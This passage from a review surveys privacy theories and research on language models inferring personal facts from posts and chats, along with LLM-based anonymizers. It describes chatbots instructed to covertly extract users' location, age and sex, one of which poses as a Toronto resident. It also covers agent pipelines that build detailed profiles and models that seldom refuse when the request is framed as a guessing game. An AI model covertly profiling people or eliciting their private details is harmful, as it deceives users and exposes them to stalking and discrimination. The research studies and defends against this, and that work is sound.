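Nissenbaum offers general principles for data primitives rather than firm recommendations. Under these principles, companies should let others inspect how they derive revealing facts from innocuous ones, be accountable for the results, and bear the burden of showing that those results do no harm.

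### Privacy as control

An older tradition defines privacy as control. Charles Fried, quoted by the legal scholar Hartzog, wrote that privacy "is the control we have over information about ourselves". Control lets two nurses make different choices about who knows which city they live in, whereas a social norm treats them alike. This is an advantage over contextual integrity, because one nurse may not care who knows, while the other may be hiding from a violent former partner.

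In practice, control usually means consenting to a privacy policy. Nissenbaum (2011), in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, argues that clearer policies cannot fix this model, because it assumes that people can understand everything relevant to their choice when they make it. Inference makes that assumption even less realistic. A fitness app's user might read the whole policy and still not know what an insurer could later learn from step counts. In Nissenbaum's theory, consent is one of many transmission principles.

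Benedict Rumbold and James Wilson proposed a form of control that covers inference. In their view, people give up their right to privacy only over the facts they meant to make public. Mainz (2022), in *Inferences and the Right to Privacy*, describes their main example before arguing against it. Annabel, a famous actress, posts her DNA online under her name to promote medical research. She does not realize that it reveals a rare disorder she has kept secret. A researcher infers the disorder from her DNA and tells the newspapers. Rumbold and Wilson conclude that he violated her privacy even though she published the DNA herself.

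They accept an awkward consequence of their view. If Sherlock Holmes met Annabel at a party and tried to deduce her illness from her stories, he would infringe her privacy just by trying, even if he never told anyone.

### Freedom to infer

Mainz takes the opposite view. Under his "Inference Principle", anyone who obtains information legitimately may infer anything from it without violating anyone's right to privacy. In his example, Smith tells Tom, a doctor, that he is on dialysis. Tom knows from a textbook that people on dialysis have failing kidneys, so he infers that Smith's kidneys are failing. Smith did not know that dialysis implied this and would rather Tom didn't know. But Smith volunteered the first fact, Tom learned the second from a textbook, and combining them is ordinary reasoning. Mainz argues that if none of these steps wronged Smith, it is hard to see how the resulting inference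 could.

Mainz models his view on Robert Nozick's theory of justice, in which any distribution of goods is just if it came about through just steps from a just starting point. He also argues that Rumbold and Wilson's view would turn some thoughts into violations of rights. Suppose Tim knows that owners of a certain pickup truck tend to vote Republican, and that his new neighbour would rather keep his politics private. On their view, Mainz says, Tim should put his fingers in his ears when the neighbour starts talking about his truck.

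That is a strong objection to policing what individuals think, but a weaker one to restricting what organizations infer. Tim can hardly help noticing, whereas a company chooses whether to run a program over a million customers' records. Mainz sees no difference in principle when Facebook makes inferences about many people, though he accepts that what a company does with an inference, such as manipulating voters, may be wrong for other reasons.

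The principle also depends on the word "legitimately", which Mainz deliberately leaves undefined. In a footnote he considers a version of the case in which Tom asks about the dialysis knowing that Smith does not realize what the answer will reveal. Mainz suggests that Tom might then have obtained the information by deception, and the principle would not protect him. The same could apply to a shop that collects purchase records to detect pregnancies, knowing that its customers suspect nothing. The dispute with Nissenbaum would then be about how the shop collected the data, which is the kind of question her norms are meant to settle.

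### Practical obscurity and aggregation

Scale matters much more if privacy depends partly on how hard facts are to find. The best-known statement of this idea is in the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *U. S. Dept. of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989). The FBI kept "rap sheets", summaries of arrests, charges and convictions, on more than 24 million people. A CBS journalist and a press freedom group requested Charles Medico's, whose family's company had alleged links to organized crime and a corrupt congressman. They argued that Medico had almost no privacy left to lose, because they wanted only what was already on public record.

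The Court disagreed. It saw "a vast difference" between records that someone might find by searching courthouses and police stations across the country and a computerized summary in one place. It reasoned that nobody would have needed to request the summary if it had been freely available. Computers also preserve what people would otherwise have forgotten. The Court adopted the government's term "practical obscurity" for what Medico stood to lose, and ruled that the FBI could withhold rap sheets on private citizens as a category.

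The opinion drew on an earlier case about disciplinary summaries that the US Air Force Academy had posted on 40 noticeboards, usually without names. In that case, the Court recognized that former colleagues might still identify a cadet from the remaining details, and it approved deleting more than the names if necessary.

Solove (2005), in *A Taxonomy of Privacy*, gives a broader account of the harm in compiling scattered facts, a practice he calls aggregation. According to a passage quoted in the Open Rights Group's *A Taxonomy of Privacy*, combined data can reveal facts that people did not expect anyone to learn when they gave up the separate pieces. The Open Rights Group adds that aggregation can also be useful, as when Amazon recommends products based on past purchases. Solove does not reduce privacy to aggregation or any other single idea, and in a reply to critics, Solove (2026) still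 describes it as many different things that resemble one another like members of a family. On that view, a theory of information flows could be right about leaked medical records and still not fully account for inference.

Aggregation explains how a series of harmless disclosures can add up to a harmful one, which Mainz's step-by-step argument leaves out. But practical obscurity describes how hard it is to search for information, and that difficulty disappears once a computer can search every courthouse's records in a second. Anyone who wants to restore it has to argue that the protection it gave was worth having, because the fact that it once existed is not in itself a reason to bring it back.

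Others may also have good reasons to find the facts. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, which lost the case, complains that the Court went further than the government had asked. US freedom of information law generally ignores who is asking, so the Court had to treat a journalist investigating a defence contractor the same way as a curious neighbour. Contextual integrity can distinguish between them because the recipient is one of its parameters.

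### A right to reasonable inferences

In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), Wachter and Mittelstadt proposed regulating inferences directly. They argued that European data protection law gave people some control over the data a company collects but very little over the inferences it draws, and they called these inferences "economy class" personal data.

Their proposal covers "high-risk" inferences. These either invade privacy or damage a reputation, or are hard to verify and yet inform important decisions, such as whether someone gets a loan. Before drawing one, an organization would have to justify three things:

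1. why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference
2. why the inference is relevant and acceptable for its purpose
3. whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable

People could then challenge an unreasonable inference. Wachter and Mittelstadt compare this to the "right to be forgotten" and call it a "right on how to be seen".

In the insurer's case, the proposal has clear advantages over the five parameters. It applies even without a sender, covers wrong predictions as well as right ones, and makes the insurer justify itself before the patient suffers harm. It is less suited to a stranger reading a single post, where there may be no important decision to review and nobody to demand a justification.

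It also requires someone to decide what counts as "acceptable". In a summary of the work on the Oxford Internet Institute's website, Wachter and Mittelstadt say society still needs standards for when it is acceptable to infer politics, sexual orientation or health from sources such as clicks. Contextual integrity could help supply those standards, so the two approaches are more compatible than their different vocabularies suggest.

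### Custom, complexity and missing norms

Because contextual integrity starts from existing norms, it may protect bad ones. Employers once routinely asked women whether they planned to have children, and a norm can become entrenched because it suits whoever has the power to enforce it. Nissenbaum concedes that her approach is conservative, but says it only presumes in favour of existing norms, which often represent a settled compromise between competing interests. Her three-layer evaluation can still overturn a norm. In the hiring example, fairness would count heavily against the old question. She admits that critics may call her picture of settled compromise naive, and replies that her evaluation is as likely as any other method to expose an unjust custom. That is a reasonable defence if people carry out the evaluation. *A Roadmap for Applying the Contextual Integrity Framework in Qualitative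 Privacy Research* (Kumar, Zimmer and Vitak, 2024) found that studies of human-computer interaction mostly identify which information flows people consider appropriate and rarely go on to evaluate them.

The law article *Trojan Horse: The Danger of Contextual Integrity* objects to the theory's complexity. A company with expensive lawyers can argue over five parameters and the purposes of a context for far longer than the person suing it can afford. Nissenbaum's article suggests a partial remedy: fixing some of the parameters in advance. In a hospital's record system, for instance, the subject is nearly always a patient and the possible recipients are limited. This works less well on the open internet, where anyone might be reading.

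New practices may have no norms, and existing norms may be disputed. Members of one forum may enjoy guessing where a photograph was taken, while another forum bans any attempt to locate a poster. Nissenbaum originally required analysts to compare a new practice with the established one it disrupted. By 2019 she had met so many practices with no real precedent that she dropped this requirement. Analysts can instead describe the new flow using the five parameters and go straight to interests, values and purposes. She adds that other accounts of privacy based on social norms do no better when the norms are missing.

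Without an entrenched norm to presume in favour of, however, the outcome depends entirely on how the analyst weighs those considerations. People often dispute purposes too. Nissenbaum notes that they disagree even about whether medicine should put prevention before cure. Still, asking about purposes can help. A nurses' forum exists partly so that nurses can complain candidly about their work, and they would stop doing so if strangers routinely used their complaints to find them. That is a reason against locating the nurse, even though there has never been a norm about trams. A hospital manager who thinks the forum should be for professional advice might not be persuaded.

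## 2023 to 2025: inferring personal facts from ordinary posts

By 2023, anyone with a chatbot could paste in a stranger's posts and ask where the stranger lived. Inferring private facts no longer took the resources of an insurer or a retailer. At the time, most privacy research on language models was about memorization, in which a model repeats text from its training data. A model trained on a web page with someone's address may reproduce the address when a user types the person's name. Memorization endangers only people whose details are in the training data, and removing those details prevents it.

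Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, a paper presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2024, drew attention to a threat without that limit. A model can infer facts about the author of any text that someone gives it, including a post written after its training ended. Their best-known example is an invented comment, modelled on real ones, from a discussion about travelling to work. The writer mentions a "nasty intersection on my commute" and adds, "I always get stuck there waiting for a hook turn". GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, correctly answered Melbourne. The clues differ greatly in value:

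- "My commute" and "always" suggest a regular trip, so the place is probably near the writer's home.
- "Intersection" is a weak style clue. Australians and North Americans use the word, while a British writer would more likely say "junction".
- "Hook turn" does nearly all the work. It is a right turn that drivers make from the left-hand lane, and Melbourne is known for it.

Melbourne is the likely answer but not a certain one, since cyclists make hook turns in other cities too. Someone who had driven in Melbourne would have guessed it at once, and anyone else could have looked it up. GPT-4 guessed it without local experience or a search, and it could do the same for thousands of other writers.

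### Five hundred Reddit profiles

Staab and colleagues collected 5,814 comments written between 2012 and early 2016 from 520 Reddit profiles. They tested how well nine models could infer eight attributes from the comments: age, sex, location, place of birth, occupation, education, income and relationship status.

The researchers labelled the profiles themselves to avoid passing personal data to contractors. They recorded each fact they could work out and rated how certain they were and how hard it was to infer, each from 1 to 5. "I am 19 years old" has a difficulty of 1. A remark about finishing high school five years ago has a difficulty of 3, because the reader has to estimate an age from it. At difficulty 5, a reader might have to search for a street corner and combine it with other clues. The main test used the 1,066 labels with a certainty of at least 3.

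The models saw only the comments, while the human labellers also saw which forum each comment came from and could use a search engine for the hardest cases. GPT-4's first guess still matched their labels 85.5% of the time, and one of its top three guesses did 95.2% of the time. The smallest version of Meta's Llama 2 scored 51% on first guesses and the largest scored 66%.

Labelling took two people a week, or 112 working hours combined. GPT-4, working on eight profiles at once, finished in 27.5 minutes for about $20. At $20 an hour, the human work would have cost roughly $2,250, so the model was about 240 times faster and 100 times cheaper. The humans also rated certainty and difficulty, which makes the comparison a little unfair to them, but correcting for that would hardly change the conclusion.

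### What the 85% measures

Nobody asked the Reddit users whether the labels were right, so GPT-4's score of 85.5% measures how often it agreed with careful readers of the same comments. When a second person labelled about a quarter of the data, the two labellers agreed on 222 of 246 attributes, and GPT-4 matched 92.7% of those 222. Some of its apparent errors therefore probably came from doubtful labels. But a second labeller cannot reveal a mistake that humans and models share, so if both assume that a worried parent is a mother, the test counts the answer as correct.

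The test also covered only what the labellers could infer. Eight attributes for 520 people make 4,160 possible facts, and the 1,066 labels cover about a quarter of them. The comments came from 381 forums that the researchers chose because they were likely to reveal such facts, including forums for particular cities and jobs. The result does not mean that GPT-4 could infer 85% of these facts about a typical Reddit user.

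Uneven base rates are another problem. Most nurses are women, so a model that guesses "woman" for the nurse with the tram will usually be right without reading the post. Sex accounted for about 26% of the labels in the main test and had only two possible answers, so a model that listed both among its three guesses would always be marked correct on those labels. This makes the 95.2% less impressive.

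Staab and colleagues also ran a test that avoids some of these problems. They had GPT-4 infer gender from tweets by 1,900 authors, taken from a 2018 competition whose data had equal numbers of men and women. The competition supplied the gender labels, so they did not depend on the researchers' own reading. GPT-4 was right for 90.2% of authors, compared with 82.2% for the best specialized program in the competition, though on a different sample. Random guessing would score about 50%, so GPT-4 was clearly getting information from the text.

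### Anonymizers and refusals

Staab and colleagues then ran the Reddit comments through a commercial anonymizer from Microsoft, which replaced the names, places, dates, ages and numbers it detected with asterisks. GPT-4's accuracy at inferring location fell from about 86% to 55%, which is still high given that the anonymizer was supposed to remove mentions of places.

The tool worked best on facts that people had stated outright, where accuracy fell from 85.0% to 43.9%. At difficulty level 3, accuracy fell only from 77.9% to 64.2%. The drop at level 5 was smaller, from 69.2% to 61.5%, but that level had only 13 labels, so the difference is a single answer. This kind of anonymizer looks for words that name something, so it can miss a clue like "hook turn", which does not name a place. Researchers later tried using language models to rewrite such clues.

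The models' safeguards blocked few requests to infer personal facts. The prompt described the task as a guessing game, and the models from OpenAI and Meta never refused it. Anthropic's refused 2.8% of requests and Google's refused 10.7%. Many of Google's refusals involved comments on subjects such as domestic violence, which may have triggered a filter meant for something else.

### Chatbots that draw people out

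A chatbot can draw out clues to personal facts by asking questions, for example about someone's commute, instead of waiting for the person to mention them. Staab and colleagues told GPT-4 to act as a friendly conversation partner while secretly trying to find out the user's location, age and sex. Testing this on real people would have raised ethical problems, so GPT-4 also played the users, with instructions not to reveal those facts. Over 224 conversations, the chatbot's first guesses were right 59.2% of the time. For sex the figure was 67.9%, not far above the 50% expected from random guessing.

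In one conversation, the simulated user was a male programmer in Zurich. The chatbot asked about coding habits where he lived, and he mentioned being surrounded by alpine peaks. The chatbot then pretended to live in Toronto and asked about winter and seasonal events, and he brought up Christmas markets and fondue. Together, those details are good clues to Switzerland. But in its hidden notes, the chatbot also treated clearing snow from a driveway as a sign that the user was a man. The guess about gender was correct, so a score based only on the final answer would not reveal the poor reasoning.

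In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) ran a randomized trial with 502 people and told them its full purpose afterwards. The chatbots that collected the most personal information either asked for it directly or helped with a request first and then asked. A third kind, which offered sympathy and stories about other people's experiences before asking, collected less than those two but significantly more than an ordinary chatbot, and people trusted it about as much as the ordinary one.

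People also gave more honest answers to the sympathetic chatbots. Of the 40 people the researchers identified as having given false details, 33 had talked to one of the two pushier kinds and four to the sympathetic kind. More than 90% of people disclosed something to the malicious chatbots, compared with 24% on an optional form. The experiment measured what people told a chatbot rather than what it could infer, but an attacker could easily combine the two. The chatbots ran on freely available models, some small, and needed only a page of instructions.

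### Three hundred simulated people

Staab and colleagues did not publish their Reddit data because it was too personal. Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues (2024), in *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference*, offered a substitute called SynthPAI, in which language models play the users of a forum. They built it in four steps:

1. GPT-4 wrote 300 profiles, each with the eight attributes and a description of the person's writing style, and the researchers checked them.
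2. A program gave each profile to a language model, which decided whether that person would join a discussion. The simulated users who joined took turns replying, with instructions to let their profiles show without stating the facts outright.
3. GPT-4 marked which facts a reader could infer from each comment, and a person reviewed every comment and corrected the marks.
4. The researchers combined the marks for each profile and kept only the labels that matched the original profile.

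SynthPAI contains 7,823 comments in 103 discussions, with 1,110 labels for whole profiles. Forty people tried to tell its comments from real Reddit comments and were right 51.9% of the time, barely better than chance. Of the 18 models tested, GPT-4 again scored highest, at 76%. Scores were about 10 points lower than on the real data, but the models ranked in much the same order.

SynthPAI's correct answers are known because the profiles were created before the comments, and anyone can use the data to compare models or defences without exposing a real person. However, it cannot show how much real people reveal. When GPT-4 writes as a 50-year-old electrician, the comments reflect how GPT-4 portrays such a person, and another model may recognize that portrayal even if real electricians write quite differently.

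The fourth step adds a less obvious bias. The human reader's labels matched the original profiles 83% of the time, and the researchers discarded the mismatches. This kept the labels accurate but removed cases in which the comments had misled a careful reader, so SynthPAI is a poor test of how often a model will be confidently wrong.

### AutoProfiler's four agents

Someone who has posted hundreds of times leaves clues scattered among jokes, arguments and outdated information. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents*, found that handing all of it to a model at once worked poorly. Their system, AutoProfiler, divides the job among four agents, which are language models with separate instructions:

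- The Strategist decides whether to fetch more posts, analyse them, check the profile or stop.
- The Retriever downloads posts in batches of ten.
- The Extractor proposes personal facts, each with its evidence and a confidence score from 1 to 5.
- The Summarizer adds the facts to the profile and resolves duplicates and contradictions.

AutoProfiler has no fixed list of facts to look for. In one example, it found a clue to a user's height in their worry about fitting into a Miata, a small sports car. It found an average of 86 facts per user for 250 very active Reddit users. Two of the researchers reviewed a sample of 1,000 facts and approved every one that had a confidence score of 4 or 5, which was nearly all of the sample. They had no independent record of the users' lives to check the facts against, which was also a weakness of the earlier Reddit labels.

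A second test used Twitter accounts of public figures, academics and doctoral students, whose details the team could check. GPT-4 got between 86% and 90% of the facts right, and the newer GPT-5 got between 89% and 91%. For the public figures, however, another copy of GPT-4 checked the answers using information from its training. A profile took about 30 seconds and cost 59 cents, compared with roughly an hour of human work. A profile this detailed can also help someone identify the account's owner, which is a separate task.

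SynthPAI allows a more direct comparison. The table shows the percentage of correct first guesses, with the real Reddit results for reference.

| Attribute | GPT-4, real Reddit | GPT-4, SynthPAI | GPT-5, SynthPAI | AutoProfiler with GPT-5, SynthPAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 97.8 | 92.8 | 93.2 | 95.7 |
| Place of birth | 92.7 | 88.0 | 89.4 | 94.8 |
| Relationship status | 91.5 | 79.2 | 81.5 | 92.5 |
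| Location | 86.2 | 80.0 | 84.5 | 89.7 |
| Age | 78.3 | 69.4 | 71.9 | 84.8 |
| Occupation | 71.6 | 73.9 | 78.2 | 97.5 |
| Education | 67.8 | 73.0 | 75.2 | 83.5 |
| Income | 62.5 | 66.7 | 68.4 | 78.9 |

Switching from GPT-4 to GPT-5 with the same simple prompt raised accuracy by less than five points on every attribute. Dividing the work among agents usually helped more. Du and colleagues warn that GPT-5's training data may have included the test, but that would not explain the gain from using agents, because GPT-4 also improved with them. Its accuracy on occupation rose from 73.9% to 95.4%.

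### Chat histories with known answers

Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, avoided doubtful labels by asking people about themselves. They studied the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed messages in which users stated facts such as their age or gender, then had Llama 3.3, an open model that was no longer among the strongest, infer three facts about the users from the remaining messages.

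Their results for each group imply the following overall accuracy, alongside the score for always choosing the most common answer:

| Fact | Always choosing the most common answer | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 66% | 76% |
| Age, in four brackets | 40% | 52% |
| Country | 43% | 81% |

The model identified countries well but was only moderately better than the simplest strategy on gender and age. For gender and country, the first 5% of a user's messages was typically enough for the model to reach a correct answer that did not change later.

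Shorter texts can reveal much less. *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (2026) tested models from several providers on social media posts and found little evidence that they did better than base rates. Always answering "White" would have been right for 79% of the people who wrote the posts. By contrast, *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) found that a model's first guess was right for 76.5% of the facts it inferred from 240 conversations. These were synthetic, so the same caution applies as for SynthPAI.

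### Stereotypes that pass for inference

Average accuracy also doesn't show which groups are misidentified most often. In Zaman and Garimella's study, Llama 3.3 labelled 165 of the 360 women as men and did not correctly identify any of the 59 users aged 45 or over. Its written explanations relied on four stereotypes: people who discuss technical subjects are men, people with technical skill are Westerners, people who write fluent English are Americans, and people with modern interests are young. It correctly identified only 53% of Pakistani users, often placing the others in the United States or Britain. Brazilians were easier to identify because the other countries were India, Nigeria and Pakistan, so writing in Portuguese was strong evidence of living in Brazil.

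A model may also guess from very little information. *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics* (2025) found that models guessed gender and politics about as accurately for suspended accounts as for active ones, apparently from the usernames. Asking a model what it has assumed about a user is also an unreliable way to find out. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) used classifiers to examine models' internal states during conversations. For one Llama model, the classifier never indicated an Asian user in conversations without stereotypes, but did in up to 24.6% of those with stereotypes about Asian people. When asked directly, the models named the stereotyped group at most 2% of the time.

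Newer models still make such mistakes, though some make far fewer. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, gave six models three handwritten exam answers to the question "What is happiness? Are you happy?" The writers were 17, 28 and 45. The 17-year-old wrote formally, calling happiness "a concept that has numerous interpretations", and the 45-year-old wrote about wanting season tickets to the ice hockey. The models first matched the answers to the three writers' ages and genders. In other sessions, they estimated the ages without being given options.

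| Model | Correct matches | Average stated confidence | Teenager's age estimated correctly without options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | 17% |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | 0% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 25% | 86% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | 0% |

Random matching would score 33%. The two least accurate models were also among the most confident, and for five of the six models, more confident answers were no more likely to be right. Lee used only three texts and chose ones that defy stereotypes, so the results cannot establish an error rate for ordinary writing. They do show that a model can be very good at choosing between given options and still fail when it has to name an age itself.

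*The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026) tested 12 models on a larger scale. The study gave each model three facts about an invented person, usually a job and a hobby or two, and asked for something personal, such as a dating profile or a description of the person's flat. Depending on the model, 35% to 49% of claims about the person went beyond the evidence. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were all between 35% and 39%. On average, 10.5% of claims were stereotypes and 31.1% had no basis. Some tasks invited invention, because three facts about a person aren't enough to describe their flat. The rate of unsupported claims was much lower when the task was choosing a gift.

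### Harm from right and wrong guesses

A correct inference can harm people by exposing something they had kept private. If a nurse hiding from a violent former partner mentions a tram in a post, a model that works out the city from that detail could put the nurse in danger. An employer might learn of an illness in the same way, or an advertiser of a pregnancy. Deleting the inference does not undo the exposure once someone has read it.

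People may act on a confident inference even when it is wrong. A website that takes a 17-year-old for an adult may remove protections meant for children. A Pakistani engineer whom a model labels American may see the wrong job advertisements and never know why. Mistakes about authorship can lead to false accusations or banned accounts. Wyss (2025), in *(Un)fair Mistakes on Social Media*, removed the real author from the candidates so that the classifier had to choose someone else. It tended to choose people who shared a demographic characteristic with the real author, so an innocent person may come under suspicion partly for belonging to the same group.

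Wrong guesses can also persist. In a small pilot by Sun and colleagues, most models kept adding inferred facts to their memory of a user, and those that added them fastest rarely removed any. The models had instructions to preserve earlier entries, so other systems may behave differently. Users can ask for a correction only if they know about the mistake, and they may have to reveal the fact they wanted to keep private.

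## 2024 to 2025: rewriting text with language models to hide its author

Changing the style of the nurse's post left the tram and the marathon in place. By 2024, a language model could often work out a writer's city from such clues and explain its reasoning, and a second model could use the explanation to edit the clues out. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers*, built a defence on this idea and called it adversarial anonymization. It works as a loop:

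1. One model plays the attacker. It guesses the protected facts, such as the author's age or city, and says which clues led to each guess.
2. A second model, the anonymizer, removes those clues or makes them more general, and changes as little else as possible.
3. The attacker tries again on the new version. The loop ends when it can no longer infer anything, or after a set number of rounds.

The anonymizer's instructions let it generalize details but not invent them, so it can change "my husband and I" to "my partner and I", but not to "my wife and I".

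Here is how two rounds might go for the nurse's first sentence, if the location is the only protected fact.

| Version | Text | What the attacker infers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Third night shift running, and the 11 tram stopped short of the hospital again because of the marathon. | One city, from the tram number, the hospital and the date of the marathon |
| After round 1 | Third night shift running, and the tram stopped short of the hospital again because of a race. | A short list of cities that have trams and held a race that day |
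| After round 2 | Third night shift running, and I had trouble getting to work again. | Nothing about the location |

In practice, the model's guesses don't always get less accurate with each round of rewriting. In one of Staab and colleagues' examples, a 45-year-old jokes about high school fashion in the late 1980s, and GPT-4 first guesses an age of 43, 44 or 45. The first round removes the decade, Texas and Madonna, and the guesses fall to between 38 and 42. The second removes the Spice Girls but leaves the neon windbreakers and shoulder pads, and the guesses rise to 42, 45 and 48. GPT-4 guesses 28 to 35 only after a third round. By then, the rewriting has replaced the windbreakers with "certain fashion choices" and removed most of the joke.

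Later versions give the anonymizer more information. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) adds a list of the revealing words to the attacker's step-by-step reasoning. In an example from *AgentStealth* (2025), hiding that a writer was married took a second, stricter revision, which also removed indirect cues such as shared joys.

### Privacy against usefulness

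Staab and colleagues tested the loop on 426 of the Reddit profiles from their earlier study, with GPT-4 as the final attacker. It inferred 86.7% of the labelled facts from the original comments and 66.3% after Microsoft's commercial anonymizer had masked names, places and dates. After five rounds of the loop, it inferred 41.6%.

They also gave each text a utility score from 0 to 1. The score averages GPT-4's ratings of readability and preserved meaning with a count of the words shared with the original. Microsoft's tool scored 0.76, and the loop still scored higher after five rounds. Fifty people rated a separate set of texts on the same scale. They gave the loop's texts 0.89 for readability and Microsoft's 0.38, largely because rows of asterisks are hard to read. However, the loop's score for preserved meaning fell from 0.79 after one round to 0.67 after three.

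The comments were more revealing after GPT-4 rewrote them five times without the attacker's feedback than after two rounds with it.

The attacker's 41.6% accuracy on anonymized text covers some facts that matter more than others. Three rounds cut its accuracy on cities to 1.3%, compared with 24.6% for Microsoft's tool, but its accuracy on countries remained at 46.1%. The attacker can also guess correctly without evidence, which no rewrite can prevent when there are only two options. In one rewritten comment about a bad haircut, it found no sign of the author's sex, guessed "male" anyway and was correct.

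### Keeping the text on the writer's own computer

A writer who uses GPT-4 to anonymize text has to send OpenAI the text they want to protect. *Look Twice before You Leap* (Duan, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) calls this a privacy paradox. Running the loop of attacker and anonymizer on a small model keeps the text on the writer's own computer, but in the paper's tests, Llama 3 8B rewrote far too much. The attacker kept reporting trivial or imaginary clues, and the anonymizer removed them all, until an expressive story had become a vague summary.

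Duan and colleagues added a third step, in which the model checks each reported clue and discards the invalid ones. The loop stops when no clues remain. Adding the check raised the rewritten texts' score for preserved meaning from 3.5 to 7.1 out of 10, while the share of facts that a much larger model inferred from them rose only from 19.5% to 21.3%.

Their comparison also included IncogniText, which plants false clues. IncogniText reduced the attacker's accuracy to 12.3%, but about two thirds of its rewrites contained information not in the original. Putting a false city in the nurse's post would mislead a stalker, but it would also mislead any colleague trying to give useful advice.

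Kim, Jeon and Shin (2025), in *Self-Refining Language Model Anonymizers via Adversarial Distillation*, trained a small model called SEAL to remove clues about a writer from text. They had GPT-4o rewrite comments by SynthPAI's invented people, try to infer personal facts from the rewrites, and judge the results. They then trained Llama 3 8B on this output to do all three tasks, so SEAL needs no outside model once trained. In one test, the tools had to hide that a software developer wrote "Debugging life like it's faulty code!" Microsoft's tool changed nothing, because the sentence names no person or place. SEAL produced "Figuring things out like they're puzzles to be solved!", which hides the writer's job but also removes the programming joke.

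In *GRASP*, Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh (2026) further trained the same kind of model by trial and error, rewarding rewrites that made an attacker less confident while staying readable and faithful to the original. They tested several methods on SynthPAI comments, using GLM-5, a newer model, as the attacker and judge.

| Method | Attacker's accuracy | Meaning preserved (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 62.0% | 1.00 |
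| Microsoft's anonymizer | 61.0% | 0.94 |
| Loop with Claude Haiku 4.5 | 36.5% | 0.76 |
| SEAL, most private round | 24.4% | 0.47 |
| GRASP, most private round | 19.5% | 0.42 |

The small local models hid more than the loop with Claude, but at these settings they kept less than half of the meaning. Users can stop after fewer rounds. At the round with the best overall balance, GRASP's meaning score was 0.61 and the attacker's accuracy was 26.0%. GRASP's advantage was smaller on a harder set of comments, where the clues were buried in the context. The loop with Claude or Gemini balanced hiding and keeping meaning slightly better on that set, though GRASP could still hide more.

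### What survives in medical notes and chats

These tests assume the attacker has only the text. But a patient's colleague may already know about a recent job loss or a weekly habit, and could use it to find the patient's record in a supposedly anonymous collection. The rest of the record might reveal a drug problem.

In *A False Sense of Privacy*, Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025) tested this on patient descriptions from US medical licensing exam questions and on real conversations with ChatGPT. They took three facts from each original record, reworded them, and used a search program to look for the matching record in the anonymized collection. They then scored how much of the original record's information the match did not reveal, from 0 (all revealed) to 1 (none revealed).

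| Treatment | Correct medical record found | Medical privacy score | Correct chat found | Chat privacy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 0.15 | 97% | 0.15 |
| Microsoft's anonymizer | 79% | 0.26 | 82% | 0.26 |
| Three rounds of the loop with GPT-4o | 54% | 0.53 | 65% | 0.46 |

Xin and colleagues conclude from the score of 0.26 that 74% of the information survived Microsoft's tool. Untouched records scored 0.15, so the tool improved privacy by only 0.11. The loop did better but still left more than half of the records easy to find. It used the list of eight attributes from the work on Reddit comments, which includes age and income but not symptoms or test results. Anyone who wants to use the loop on medical notes has to think of every attribute to add to that list.

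Differential privacy does not need such a list. Xin and colleagues used it to train a model to write synthetic patient descriptions, and the medical privacy score rose to 0.90, even with a very loose privacy budget of ε = 1,024. But the synthetic descriptions did not help a model answer the exam questions. It answered 42% correctly with them, compared with 69% with the original descriptions and 44% with no description.

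### How well people foresee and block inferences

People will use such tools only if they realize that a text reveals something. Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond PII*, showed 240 US adults short SynthPAI comments, each chosen to reveal one of the eight attributes, and asked which attributes a chatbot could infer. Participants recognized the revealed attribute 48% of the time, compared with 40% for random answers. They did best on location and relationship status, at over 60%, and worst on occupation, at 21%. Each participant saw four comments, and only 8% got all four right.

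The researchers then told participants which attribute each comment revealed and asked them to rewrite it. ChatGPT received the same information in a single request, without repeated feedback from an attacker. The researchers also tried Rescriber, a tool that detects personal information and replaces it with a placeholder or makes it more general.

| Who rewrote the comment | Inference blocked |
|---|---|
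| ChatGPT | 50.0% |
| Participants | 27.6% |
| Rescriber, using placeholders | 24.0% |
| Rescriber, using general terms | 12.0% |

Rescriber's figures cover only the 78% of comments in which it detected anything. It looks for explicit personal details, so its poor result mainly confirms that hiding those details is a different task from hiding the author.

Many participants reworded clues without removing them. In one comment, a taxi driver wrote of getting more respect from people for "driving them around". One participant changed this to giving them rides, which still suggested a driver, while ChatGPT changed it to "interacting with them". ChatGPT could also miss clues. It hid the name of Munich's Residenz palace but left in references to an executed monarch and ornate halls. One participant hid the city by calling the monarch a man and the palace a "local ghost story spot".

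In a sample of 124 rewrites, paraphrasing was the most common strategy and worked 37% of the time, compared with 67% for generalizing and 71% for adding ambiguity. The researchers tried to include equal numbers of successes and failures, so these figures can help rank the strategies but overstate how often each one works. Even the 27.6% success rate may be too high, because writers outside a study aren't told which fact a post reveals, though they might try harder to hide their own secrets.

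### Methods aimed at style

Deleting the mention of a tram from the nurse's post still leaves clues in the writing style, such as the word "whilst". Staab and colleagues did not study style, but others were using language models to improve on the clumsy automatic tools for disguising it from the 2010s.

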